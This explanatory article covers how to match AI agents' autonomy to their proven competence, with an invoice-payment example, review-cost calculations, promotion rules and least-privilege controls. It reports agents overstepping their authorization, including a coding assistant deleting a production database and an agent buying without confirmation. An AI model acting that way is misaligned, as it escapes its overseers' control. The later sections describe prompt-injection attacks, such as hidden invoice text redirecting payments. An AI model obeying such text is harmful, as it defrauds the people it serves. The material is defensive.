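# Matching the autonomy of AI agents to their demonstrated competence

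## What it means to match autonomy to competence

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, over several steps, towards a goal someone has given it. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment system. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide whether it may act alone, act within limits, or act only after a person agrees. Matching an agent's autonomy to its competence means basing that decision on evidence of what the agent does reliably.

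The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that two leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Software with both properties can do a lot of work before a person checks it.

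Suppose a company runs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders, drafts payments, releases them, and changes the bank details on file when a supplier reports that it has moved banks. These five jobs require much the same skills, mostly reading documents and filling in fields, but they differ in how much harm a mistake can do. A misread invoice may waste a few minutes of someone's time. A wrong payment loses money that the company may not get back, and wrong bank details send every later payment for that supplier to a stranger until someone notices.

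### Capability, competence, authority and permission

Autonomy is the extent to which people have set an agent up to act without their involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that a developer can change while the model, tools and surroundings stay the same, and divides it into five levels according to the role left to the user. In the paper's examples, an agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day in the background of an application. The calculator agent may be quite weak, but it can do hardly any damage.

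In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil observe that an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. They grade each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can have, but doesn't determine how much it gets within that limit. For example, one of the company's data-engineering agents rated high on capability, but the company held it to a lower level of autonomy because of risk, reversibility and the organisation's readiness.

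Capability here means what an agent can do at its best, and competence means how reliably it does a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap between the two. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two test sets, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy rose over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. In the customer-service tasks, where the agents issued refunds and changed bookings, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The customer-service set had only 26 usable tasks, so its results for any single model are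 rough.

A modest model can also be good enough. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports a test of invoice reconciliation, a job close to the accounts example. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which anyone can download, reached 100% success, matching OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither model is among the most capable now, but that hardly matters for this task. However, the test used fixed prompts, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a supplier's photograph of a crumpled page.

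An agent's authority is what those entitled to decide have allowed it to do. A permission is the technical access that lets it read, change, send, spend or delete something. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "permission" slightly differently, to mean a single allowed operation in a policy, but they make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the actions it may take. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read the supplier file, and the only login available can also edit it. The agent then has permission to change bank details but no authority to do so.

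Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within their authorization when they are technically able to exceed it. For example, an agent could delete the files in its workspace but was not permitted to. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Instructions in ordinary language also often leave the limits of authorization vague. "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

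### When checking an action pays

A short calculation with invented figures illustrates how competence bears on autonomy. A real accounts department would have to find its own figures.

Let p be the chance that an action the agent proposes is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let d be the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss on each action is p × L. With review, a wrong action gets through only when the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The difference between the two is p × d × L. Checking therefore pays when

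p × d × L > c.

The comparison is old. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, call it standard in research on classifiers that can hand a case to someone else, and credit Chow with establishing that option. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for invoices and bank statements, in which review has the lower expected loss when the chance that a field is correct falls below 1 − r − c/L. Here r is the chance that an error remains after review. If the reviewer introduces no new errors, r equals p × (1 − d), and the condition reduces to the one above.

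Suppose an agent that makes payments gets one in 500 wrong, each wrong payment loses £2,000, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. Each check costs £1 in staff time and saves £2 on average, so checking is worthwhile. With that reviewer, checking breaks even when the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong.

Suppose a better model, or tidier invoices, brings the rate down to one in 5,000. Even a perfect reviewer, with d equal to 1, would then save only 40p a check. More careful reviewing cannot make a £1 check worthwhile, so the company would have to make it cheaper or drop it.

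A wrong change to bank details diverts every payment that follows, so this example sets the loss, L, at £200,000. At one error in 5,000, a perfect reviewer still saves an average of £40 per check, and a reviewer who caught only one wrong change in 40 would cover the cost of checking. The same agent, with the same error rate, should therefore release payments alone but wait for a person to check any change to bank details.

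The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly refused actions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the general problem, which goes back to the economists Sah and Stiglitz. An organisation that screens proposals faces one loss from accepting a bad proposal and another from rejecting a good one. In the earlier payments example with one error in 500, each check gains £1 after its own cost. If the reviewer also blocks one correct payment in 100, and each blocked payment costs £50 in late fees and phone calls, about half of that gain disappears. Once a wrongful refusal costs more than about £100, the company does better without the check.

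Yu and colleagues give a related condition for when the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. Handing over a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on those cases. For example, a clerk who is right 99 times in 100 would lower accuracy by redoing the work of an agent that is right 499 times in 500. In their test, the break-even accuracy was about 93%.

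The rule also assumes that p is known, but p is hard to estimate. Suppose the company tries the agent on 100 payments. If the true error rate is one in 500, the trial has an 82% chance of showing no errors; if it is one in 5,000, the chance is 98%. A trial with no errors therefore does little to show whether the agent's payments need checking.

Estimating the risk of each case is difficult when errors are rare. Yu and colleagues worked with a frozen classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and they assumed that a missed warm day is as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm as bad as three. If the reviewer is perfect, it is then worth checking a "safe" prediction once its chance of error passes 1%, and a "too warm" prediction once it passes 33%. An elaborate estimator ranked the classifier's mistakes slightly better than the classifier's plain confidence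 did. But using it led to a higher average loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day against 0.416, because it had to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 past days. River forecasts differ from invoices, but anyone who applies the checking rule to rare errors will face the same difficulty.

Actions can also depend on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model of the same trade-off in which harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions, because one unchecked mistake can lead to another. Without that feedback, it is best to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. With it, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost should still have about a fifth of its actions reviewed, though the fraction depends on assumed parameters. In the accounts department, for example, a payment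 can match its invoice exactly and still go to the wrong place because the agent changed the supplier file a month earlier.

### Granting too much and granting too little

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want trust in an agent to match its true capabilities. A company can trust an agent too much or too little.

If it grants too much, every unchecked action carries an expected loss of p × L. Suppose that suppliers send 500 changes of bank details a year and that the agent, working alone, gets one in 5,000 wrong. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, whereas checking all 500 changes would cost £500. In about nine years out of ten nothing goes wrong, so removing the check looks sensible, but a single error loses the company £200,000. Real agents have already failed in this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant,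 which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Granting an agent too little autonomy costs less per action than granting too much, but the company bears that cost every day. Suppose the same company releases 30,000 payments a year, of which one in 5,000 is wrong, and checks them all. The checks cost £30,000, and a perfect reviewer stops six bad payments worth £12,000 in total, so the company loses £18,000 and delays its payments. Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-consequence work, monitoring can add so much cost that a human worker becomes cheaper, in which case the company has no reason to use an agent.

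Too many checks can also weaken the ones that matter. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the quality of review can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who, after too many prompts, click "approve" by reflex. A clerk who has already approved 200 correct payments that day is less likely to notice one with a false bank account. Requiring approval for small actions can therefore make it easier for a harmful large one to get through, because both draw on the same person's attention.

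### Four views of how to make the match

Proposals for setting an agent's autonomy fall into four broad views, and each works mainly on a different quantity in the calculation.

Those who want agents to earn autonomy in steps focus on p, the probability of an error. The agent starts under close supervision and gains freedom as its record shows that errors have become rare. For the invoice agent, a fall from one wrong payment in 500 to one in 5,000 is the sort of evidence that would justify dropping the check on payments.

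Limiting permissions by possible harm reduces L, the loss from an error. Suppose the payment system caps each payment the agent releases at £500. Even if the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong and a reviewer catches half of these errors, a check saves at most 50p on average, so the company can do without it even though the agent has not improved.

The view that people should approve irreversible actions depends on d. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no loss, however large L is, so this view needs evidence that people catch wrong actions.

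Certifying an agent's competence for a defined domain means tying the certificate to the conditions under which someone measured p. An error rate measured on typed invoices in one currency from long-standing suppliers is good evidence about similar invoices, but poor evidence about handwritten ones from a new supplier abroad. The certificate would record those conditions, and the agent would have to stop or call a person when an invoice fell outside them.

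## The view that autonomy should be earned step by step

A company that has just installed an invoice agent knows little about how the agent will cope with the company's own suppliers. On the step-by-step view, a person should at first check everything the agent does, and the company should remove a check only when the record shows that the check rarely finds a mistake.

The main argument for expanding autonomy step by step is that supervised work produces good evidence of an agent's competence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail a task they have already solved once, so a vendor's demonstration proves little. A record of supervised work comes from the company's real invoices, including the smudged scans and odd discounts that no test designer thought of. Collecting it also costs the company little, because clerks stop many of the mistakes before any money leaves the account.

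Working in steps also gives the company a way to correct excessive caution. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of NASA's early Mars rovers. Failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers and never made full use of their abilities. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) likewise found that the armed forces were underusing proven functions such as automated take-off and landing. A promotion rule requires someone to review the record periodically and decide whether the original caution still makes sense.

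### Scales of autonomy

The idea of dividing autonomy into levels is nearly fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a ten-level scale while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the shortened version that most later researchers cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", which is much less than the work of an accounts department. Sheridan later said he was somewhat surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

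The same invoice agent could work at any of the five levels that Feng and colleagues describe.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The clerk decides which invoices to process and in what order, and the agent helps on request, for instance by filling in a payment form. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The clerk and the agent agree on a plan and divide the invoices between them. The clerk might keep those from foreign suppliers, and can take over any invoice the agent is working on. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks about things the clerk is likely to know, such as whether a supplier normally bills delivery separately. The clerk can comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit the agent's work directly.

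At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential, such as release a payment. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for work with many low-stakes decisions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though they allow for exceptions such as a closed test environment, or work so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. A company that wants to hold back one doubtful payment without shutting down the agent should therefore stop at level 4.

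Feng and colleagues call these sketches "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company can use them to say that its agent works at level 3, but not to decide when level 4 is justified.

### A rule for promotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for moving an agent between levels of autonomy. The agent has a separate level for each skill. It begins by observing, and a person can then authorize it to write drafts in a sandbox, where someone reviews every draft. At the next level, its drafts are real proposals, which a person must approve before they take effect. At the top level, the agent acts alone under monitoring, and the person handles exceptions.

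After the sandbox stage, promotion depends mainly on how often people correct the agent. The company divides the agent's output for one skill into consecutive windows of N items. The correction rate of a window, ρ, is the number of items that needed a human correction divided by N. A skill moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
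- The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold, τ.
- If the company has a validated automatic quality score, a set share of the items in the window reaches an acceptable score.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

In symbols, the two conditions on the correction rate in window t are

ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3) and ρ(t) ≤ τ.

The agent cannot promote itself. The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate rises above a separate threshold, or when a measure of uncertainty shows that the inputs have become too unfamiliar. To be promoted again, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization.

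Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the thresholds. The company can use the checking calculation to choose τ. If every correction fixes a real error, the correction rate ρ equals p × d, so a check saves ρ × L on average. If a check costs £1 and the loss is £2,000, checking costs more than it saves once corrections fall below one in 2,000 payments. Suppose the company sets τ at that rate and uses windows of 2,000 payments. At 30,000 payments a year, each window takes about three and a half weeks.

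| Window | Corrections in 2,000 payments | Lower than three windows earlier? | At most one in 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | No earlier window | No |
| 2 | 9 | No earlier window | No |
| 3 | 10 | No earlier window | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes (3 against 14) | No |
| 5 | 1 | Yes (1 against 9) | Yes |

The small rise in window 3 does not matter, because the rule compares windows three apart. Suppose the company also has a program that scores each draft from 0 to 1, and wants 95% of drafts to score at least 0.8. In window 5, 1,930 of the 2,000 drafts meet that mark, 30 more than required. The finance manager signs, and after 10,000 payments and about four months the agent starts to release payments alone. If the company sets the demotion threshold at four corrections per window, a fifth correction in one window sends the agent back to waiting for approval.

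The same calculation has a very different result for bank details. If a wrong change loses £200,000, checking saves money until fewer than one in 200,000 changes needs correcting. At 500 changes a year, the agent would take 400 years to process that many, so on these figures it could never earn the right to change bank details alone.

### Problems with the rule

The requirement that the correction rate must fall penalises agents that are good from the start. Suppose the agent has matched invoices to purchase orders since its first day without a correction. Its correction rate cannot fall below zero, so it can never be promoted for this skill, although it could be if it had started badly and improved. A delay in signing can also disqualify an agent. If the finance manager had put off signing after window 5, and the agent had then gone four windows without a correction, it would no longer have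 qualified at the end of the fourth. Weber and Taneja want the condition to detect improvement, but the company cares whether errors are rare, so it would do better to require only that the rate has not risen.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the company slips known errors into the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose it plants 40 wrong payments in window 5, without counting them towards the correction rate, and the clerk catches 20. Then d is about a half, and a correction rate of one in 2,000 suggests that about one payment in 1,000 is wrong.

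If the clerk catches only two of the 40 planted errors, the same single correction suggests that one payment in 100 is wrong. That clerk's checks are barely worth £1 each, but a reviewer who caught nine errors in ten would save £18 a check, so the company should improve the review rather than abandon it. Seeded checks can reveal a weak reviewer, but the promotion formula doesn't include the reviewer's catch rate, so a skill can qualify even if nobody has measured it. The result also depends on which errors the company plants, because a clerk who notices every wrong amount may still miss a false account number.

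After a promotion, the correction rate is harder to interpret because people check less of the work. Suppose the clerk now checks one payment in ten, still catches half the errors in those, and the agent deteriorates until one payment in 50 is wrong. In a window of 2,000 payments, 40 are wrong. The clerk sees four of them and corrects two, and the other 38, worth £76,000, go out. Two corrections in 2,000 payments is a rate of 0.1%, half the demotion threshold. If the company divides by the 200 payments the clerk checked instead, the rate is 1%, five times the threshold. An automatic quality score could still cover every payment, but it would help only if the scorer can detect this kind of error.

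No agent moved up a tier in Weber and Taneja's pilot. They used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, with a Qwen model writing the answers and a Gemma model scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from a collection of professional material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into guides to method and style. When they shifted the requests to a new topic, the average dropped to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. They present this as an illustration and report no confidence intervals. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, a company in this business. Their promotion rule is a clear proposal, but nobody has yet shown that agents promoted under it are safe to leave alone.

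### Trainee doctors and new drivers

Hospitals have long given trainees more independence as they learn. The medical educator Olle ten Cate formalized this practice with the entrustable professional activity, a piece of clinical work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe the learner. In occupational therapy, *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* sets out one such activity in eight parts, including the risks if the trainee fails, the level of supervision the trainee should reach at each stage of training, and an expiry date.

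Medical scales also have finer steps than the Digital Apprentice, whose agent goes straight from needing approval for every output to acting alone. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, which covers radiation technologists in Taiwan, divides indirect supervision into three stages. The supervisor first checks everything, then only the key items, and then the key items only if needed. An accounts department could likewise have a clerk check all of an agent's payments at first, then only those above £5,000, and later only large payments that look unusual.

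Supervisors also need grounds for their judgment. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, clinical teachers rated how far they would trust a student with the next patient, from not at all to unsupervised. Before rating, they had to state whether they had directly observed the student caring for patients and felt able to judge. They could answer "unable to evaluate", which the researchers treated as missing data. But under Weber and Taneja's rule, a payment that the clerk approved without checking counts as needing no correction.

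In practice, supervisors on a ward often decide how much to trust a trainee implicitly and under the pressure of clinical demand, according to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*. An accounts department at the end of the month faces similar pressure to trust an AI agent without checking it carefully. The right amount of trust also varies with the case. A supervisor might let a student take a history alone from a 29-year-old with a cough, but hesitate over a 49-year-old who also has chest pain. Entrustment ratings are judgments too, so they cannot establish that patients are safer.

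Graduated driver licensing has more direct evidence of safety, because researchers can count crashes. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* describes the usual American system. Learners may drive only with a fully licensed driver. In the intermediate phase they may drive alone, but with restrictions on night driving and, in many states, on carrying young passengers. A full licence removes these restrictions.

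*Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* cites a study by Kaafarani and colleagues that compared crashes before and after a 2007 licensing law. Crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, by 25% among those aged 18 to 20, and by 15% among those aged 25 to 29. If the 15% fall in the oldest group reflects a general improvement in road safety, the law may account for a fall of about a quarter among the youngest drivers.

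Other results are less favourable. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that many studies link strong licensing programmes to fewer fatal crashes at 16, but some link them to more at 18. Some experts suspect that teenagers wait until they turn 18 to avoid the restrictions, and then start driving without the gradual introduction. Something similar could happen in an office if staff who find the supervised agent slow switch to an unrestricted tool.

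It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from better driving. A teenager who may not drive at night has fewer opportunities to crash, and few studies have measured how much the laws reduce driving. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, provide some evidence that skill matters too. Among 136,643 people aged 16 to 24, applicants aged 16 and 17 did better in the licence examination than older applicants, who were exempt from graduated licensing and compulsory training. The training may explain the difference, though, and better examination results don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. A company should be equally careful when an agent causes few losses in its first year, because the agent may have been allowed to do too little to cause more.

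The comparison with people fails in several respects. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent, leaving the agent with a track record that belongs to the old model, whereas a doctor remains the same person after qualifying. A fixed model also does not improve with practice, as a learner driver does, unless the surrounding system changes the information it works from. Weber and Taneja's system does this by storing corrections and using them to guide later answers, and it can also retrain the model on them. An automatic quality test is meant to reject bad updates, but the agent does not have to earn its tier again after an update.

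Another difference is that a new driver drives one car, while a newly promoted agent may handle all of a company's payments, so it can repeat a single misreading hundreds of times before anyone notices. Software is easier to assess than a person in one respect, because the company can give an agent the same old invoices after every update and compare the results, whereas a trainee will remember the invoices.

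### One level or several

Some researchers object to any single scale of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A single level does not compare the two, so it cannot show whether a machine has too much freedom or too little. For example, an invoice agent at level 4 may be very good or very bad at its work.

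The order of the levels is also doubtful. Johnson and colleagues point out that filtering the options can be more powerful than choosing among them. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, a computer that narrows the options to a few has little autonomy. But suppose the invoice agent shows the clerk three invoices to pay today, and the clerk cannot see the rest. The agent has then decided which suppliers will wait, even though the clerk makes the final choice.

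The Defense Science Board reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they were counterproductive, partly because they wrongly implied that a vehicle operates at a single level for a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the person and computer can share the work differently in each.

Setting a separate level for each skill, as Weber and Taneja do, answers much of this objection. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, instead sets a level for each kind of action, whether reading, writing, sending, spending or deleting. The levels run from a person doing all the work to an agent acting alone with an audit afterwards. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails may read mailboxes on its own, but a person approves every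 deletion. If the agent quarantines suspicious messages instead of deleting them, it can handle routine removals alone, because an administrator can restore the messages.

Under the matrix, agents also earn autonomy step by step. An agent can gain more autonomy when its record supports it, but every grant has an end date. The security team writes down in advance what would make it withdraw the grant, such as the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model or version is also a reason to reopen the decision, so the new agent is not automatically credited with its predecessor's record.

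Sorting by kind of action can still be too coarse. Correcting a typing error in a draft payment and changing a supplier's bank details are both "writing", but a mistake in the first wastes a few minutes, while a mistake in the second could cost £200,000. If the company followed Zeltser's advice to weigh how far a mistake could spread against how fast someone can reverse it, it would separate the two. But each further division leaves fewer past actions for judging the agent's competence at each job.

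Separate levels also do not account for how jobs affect each other. Johnson and colleagues warn that automating one part of a task changes how people and machines depend on each other in the rest. Suppose the clerk who approves payments sometimes notices an unfamiliar account number. Once the agent releases payments alone, nobody sees those numbers, and a wrong change to bank details will go unnoticed for longer. Letting the agent change bank details is then riskier, even though it is no worse at doing so. Before letting the agent release payments alone, the company should therefore find out which of the agent's mistakes in other jobs the clerk has been catching.

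## The view that permissions should be limited by possible harm

A promotion rule depends on a record of past work, which a new agent does not have. Even a long record may be a poor guide to future work once the vendor replaces the model or a fraudster sends a forged invoice. The alternative view is that the company should consider the worst an agent could do with its access and remove any access the work does not need, however well the agent performs.

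The rule is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This principle, which they called least privilege, was mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. For instance, a program that prints reports should not be able to delete the files it prints from, however rarely it goes wrong.

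A limit on losses works even if the company does not know how often the agent makes mistakes, which is hard to learn from a short trial. If the payment system refuses any payment above £500, the company knows from the first day that it cannot lose more than £500 on a single payment.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the argument. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text in an invoice telling it to pay a different account. An agent that misreads one legitimate invoice in 5,000 might obey that text every time, so its record with legitimate invoices is a poor guide to how it will handle an attack. The attacker will also choose the most damaging action available, so the worst case matters more than the average.

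### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three causes of excessive agency.

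The first is excessive functionality, where the agent has tools it does not need. A company might install an email tool so that the invoice agent can read suppliers' messages, but the tool can also send and delete messages. The second is excessive permissions, where the tool is suitable but the account it uses has too many rights, like the login that lets the invoice agent edit a supplier file it only needs to read. The third is excessive autonomy, where the agent can take a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

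OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, logging in with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on every message. The first two measures work even if the user doesn't check the messages.

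Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects practitioners' judgment as well as incidents. OWASP ranked prompt injection first but acknowledged that it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. It suggested that security teams' efforts keep the count low. The rise of excessive agency is therefore better evidence of growing concern than of growing damage. OWASP now advises designers to assume that a model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions, and to limit what it can do when that happens.

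### Least privilege for the invoice agent

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices, The Stack reported. To apply least privilege to such an agent, a company could start by listing what each job requires. The limits below are invented examples.

| Job | What the agent may read | What it may change | Limit |
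|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Invoice inbox | Nothing | Cannot send or delete email |
| Match invoices to orders | Invoices, purchase orders | The record of matches | Cannot edit an order |
| Draft payments | Matched invoices, supplier file | Drafts | Account number must come from the supplier file |
| Release payments | Drafts | Payment status | £500 each, £25,000 a day |
| Change bank details | Suppliers' requests | A proposed change | A clerk applies it |

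The company then creates a separate login for each row, so that the login for reading the supplier file cannot edit it. It can also divide the work between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies wrote together, suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries between them. An agent that reads suppliers' emails would then have no access to the payment system, so it could not follow a hidden instruction to pay someone. Some risk remains because that agent passes information to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes injected instructions that cross from one agent to another in this way.

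The agencies also recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The invoice agent could receive a credential that expires when the morning's batch is finished, so anyone who stole it in the afternoon couldn't use it. The payment system must also check the agent's rights at every request. In one of the agencies' scenarios, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one of the agent's components uses those permissions to reach customers' accounts.

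These limits have to be enforced in the payment system and the database. A line in the agent's prompt such as "never pay more than £500" is only an instruction to the model, which may misread it or follow a contrary instruction in an invoice. OWASP advises developers to enforce authorization in the systems that the agent calls, and to check every request there. Saltzer and Schroeder called a similar principle complete mediation. If the payment system refuses any amount over £500, the limit holds regardless of the model's reasoning.

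Another of the agencies' scenarios shows what can happen otherwise. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted name, and the agent's skill at procurement would not have helped prevent the attack.

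### Limits on the total

A £500 limit on each payment does not limit how much the company can lose in a day. If n payments go out before anyone notices a problem, and each is at most m, the loss can reach n × m. An agent that released one £500 payment a second would send out £1.8 million in an hour. If the payment system also sets a limit T on the total, the loss cannot exceed the smaller of n × m and T.

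An average error rate can hide the risk of many errors at once. At one error in 500, the company would expect 60 of its 30,000 payments a year to be wrong, or about one every four working days. But a hidden instruction or a repeated misreading could make every payment in a batch wrong.

Suppose 100 of the day's payments are below £500 and average £200, so the agent normally releases £20,000 a day. A daily limit of £25,000 leaves some room for busy days. If a clerk reconciles the bank statement every morning before the agent starts, the worst loss is one day's total, £25,000. If the clerk reconciles it only at the end of the week, the worst loss is £125,000. OWASP similarly treats rate limits as a way to give someone time to notice a problem. Rate limits cannot prevent the first wrong payment, and they may delay some correct ones at the end of the month.

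Changes to bank details are harder to limit because they have no amount, but the company can limit the payments that follow. Suppose the payment system sends at most £500 to a newly changed account until the supplier confirms, through contact details the company already had, that the money has arrived. A wrong change then loses £500 instead of £200,000. At one error in 5,000, checking each change in advance would save an average of at most 10p, so the agent could make the changes alone. Under the promotion rule, it would have needed 400 years to qualify. Collecting the confirmations also takes time, but the supplier knows better than a clerk looking at a form whether the money has reached it.

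Limiting the worst possible harm does not prevent ordinary errors. If the agent made one error in every 500 payments, it would get 50 of the year's 25,000 small payments wrong and lose about £10,000. Checking every small payment would cost £25,000, so the company would have to accept the loss or find a more accurate agent.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Fixed limits suit an accounts department, where the same jobs recur. But a general office assistant may need to send email for one task and not for the next. Writing new permissions by hand each time would take longer than many of the tasks.

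*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this by placing a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, a list of rules about tools and the values the agent passes to them. A policy for one invoice might allow a payment only to supplier 118 and only up to £430. The checker decides whether to allow each call without using a language model. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and it blocks calls that no rule covers.

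A language model does write the policy, though. It sees the user's request and the available tools, and drafts the first rules before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any proposal that would allow something new needs approval. If hidden text in an invoice persuades the model to add a stranger's account, the addition therefore waits for someone to approve it.

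Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test set, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

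In these runs the system automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore reflect the quality of the model's rules, not the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. The first policy, without later changes, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When Shi and colleagues assumed that a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and would reject a malicious recipient, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

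GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones resist these attacks much better without any such limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and a different set of attacks might have ranked the models differently. But GPT-5.6 Sol is very capable, so a company cannot infer from an agent's general ability that it will resist a forged invoice.

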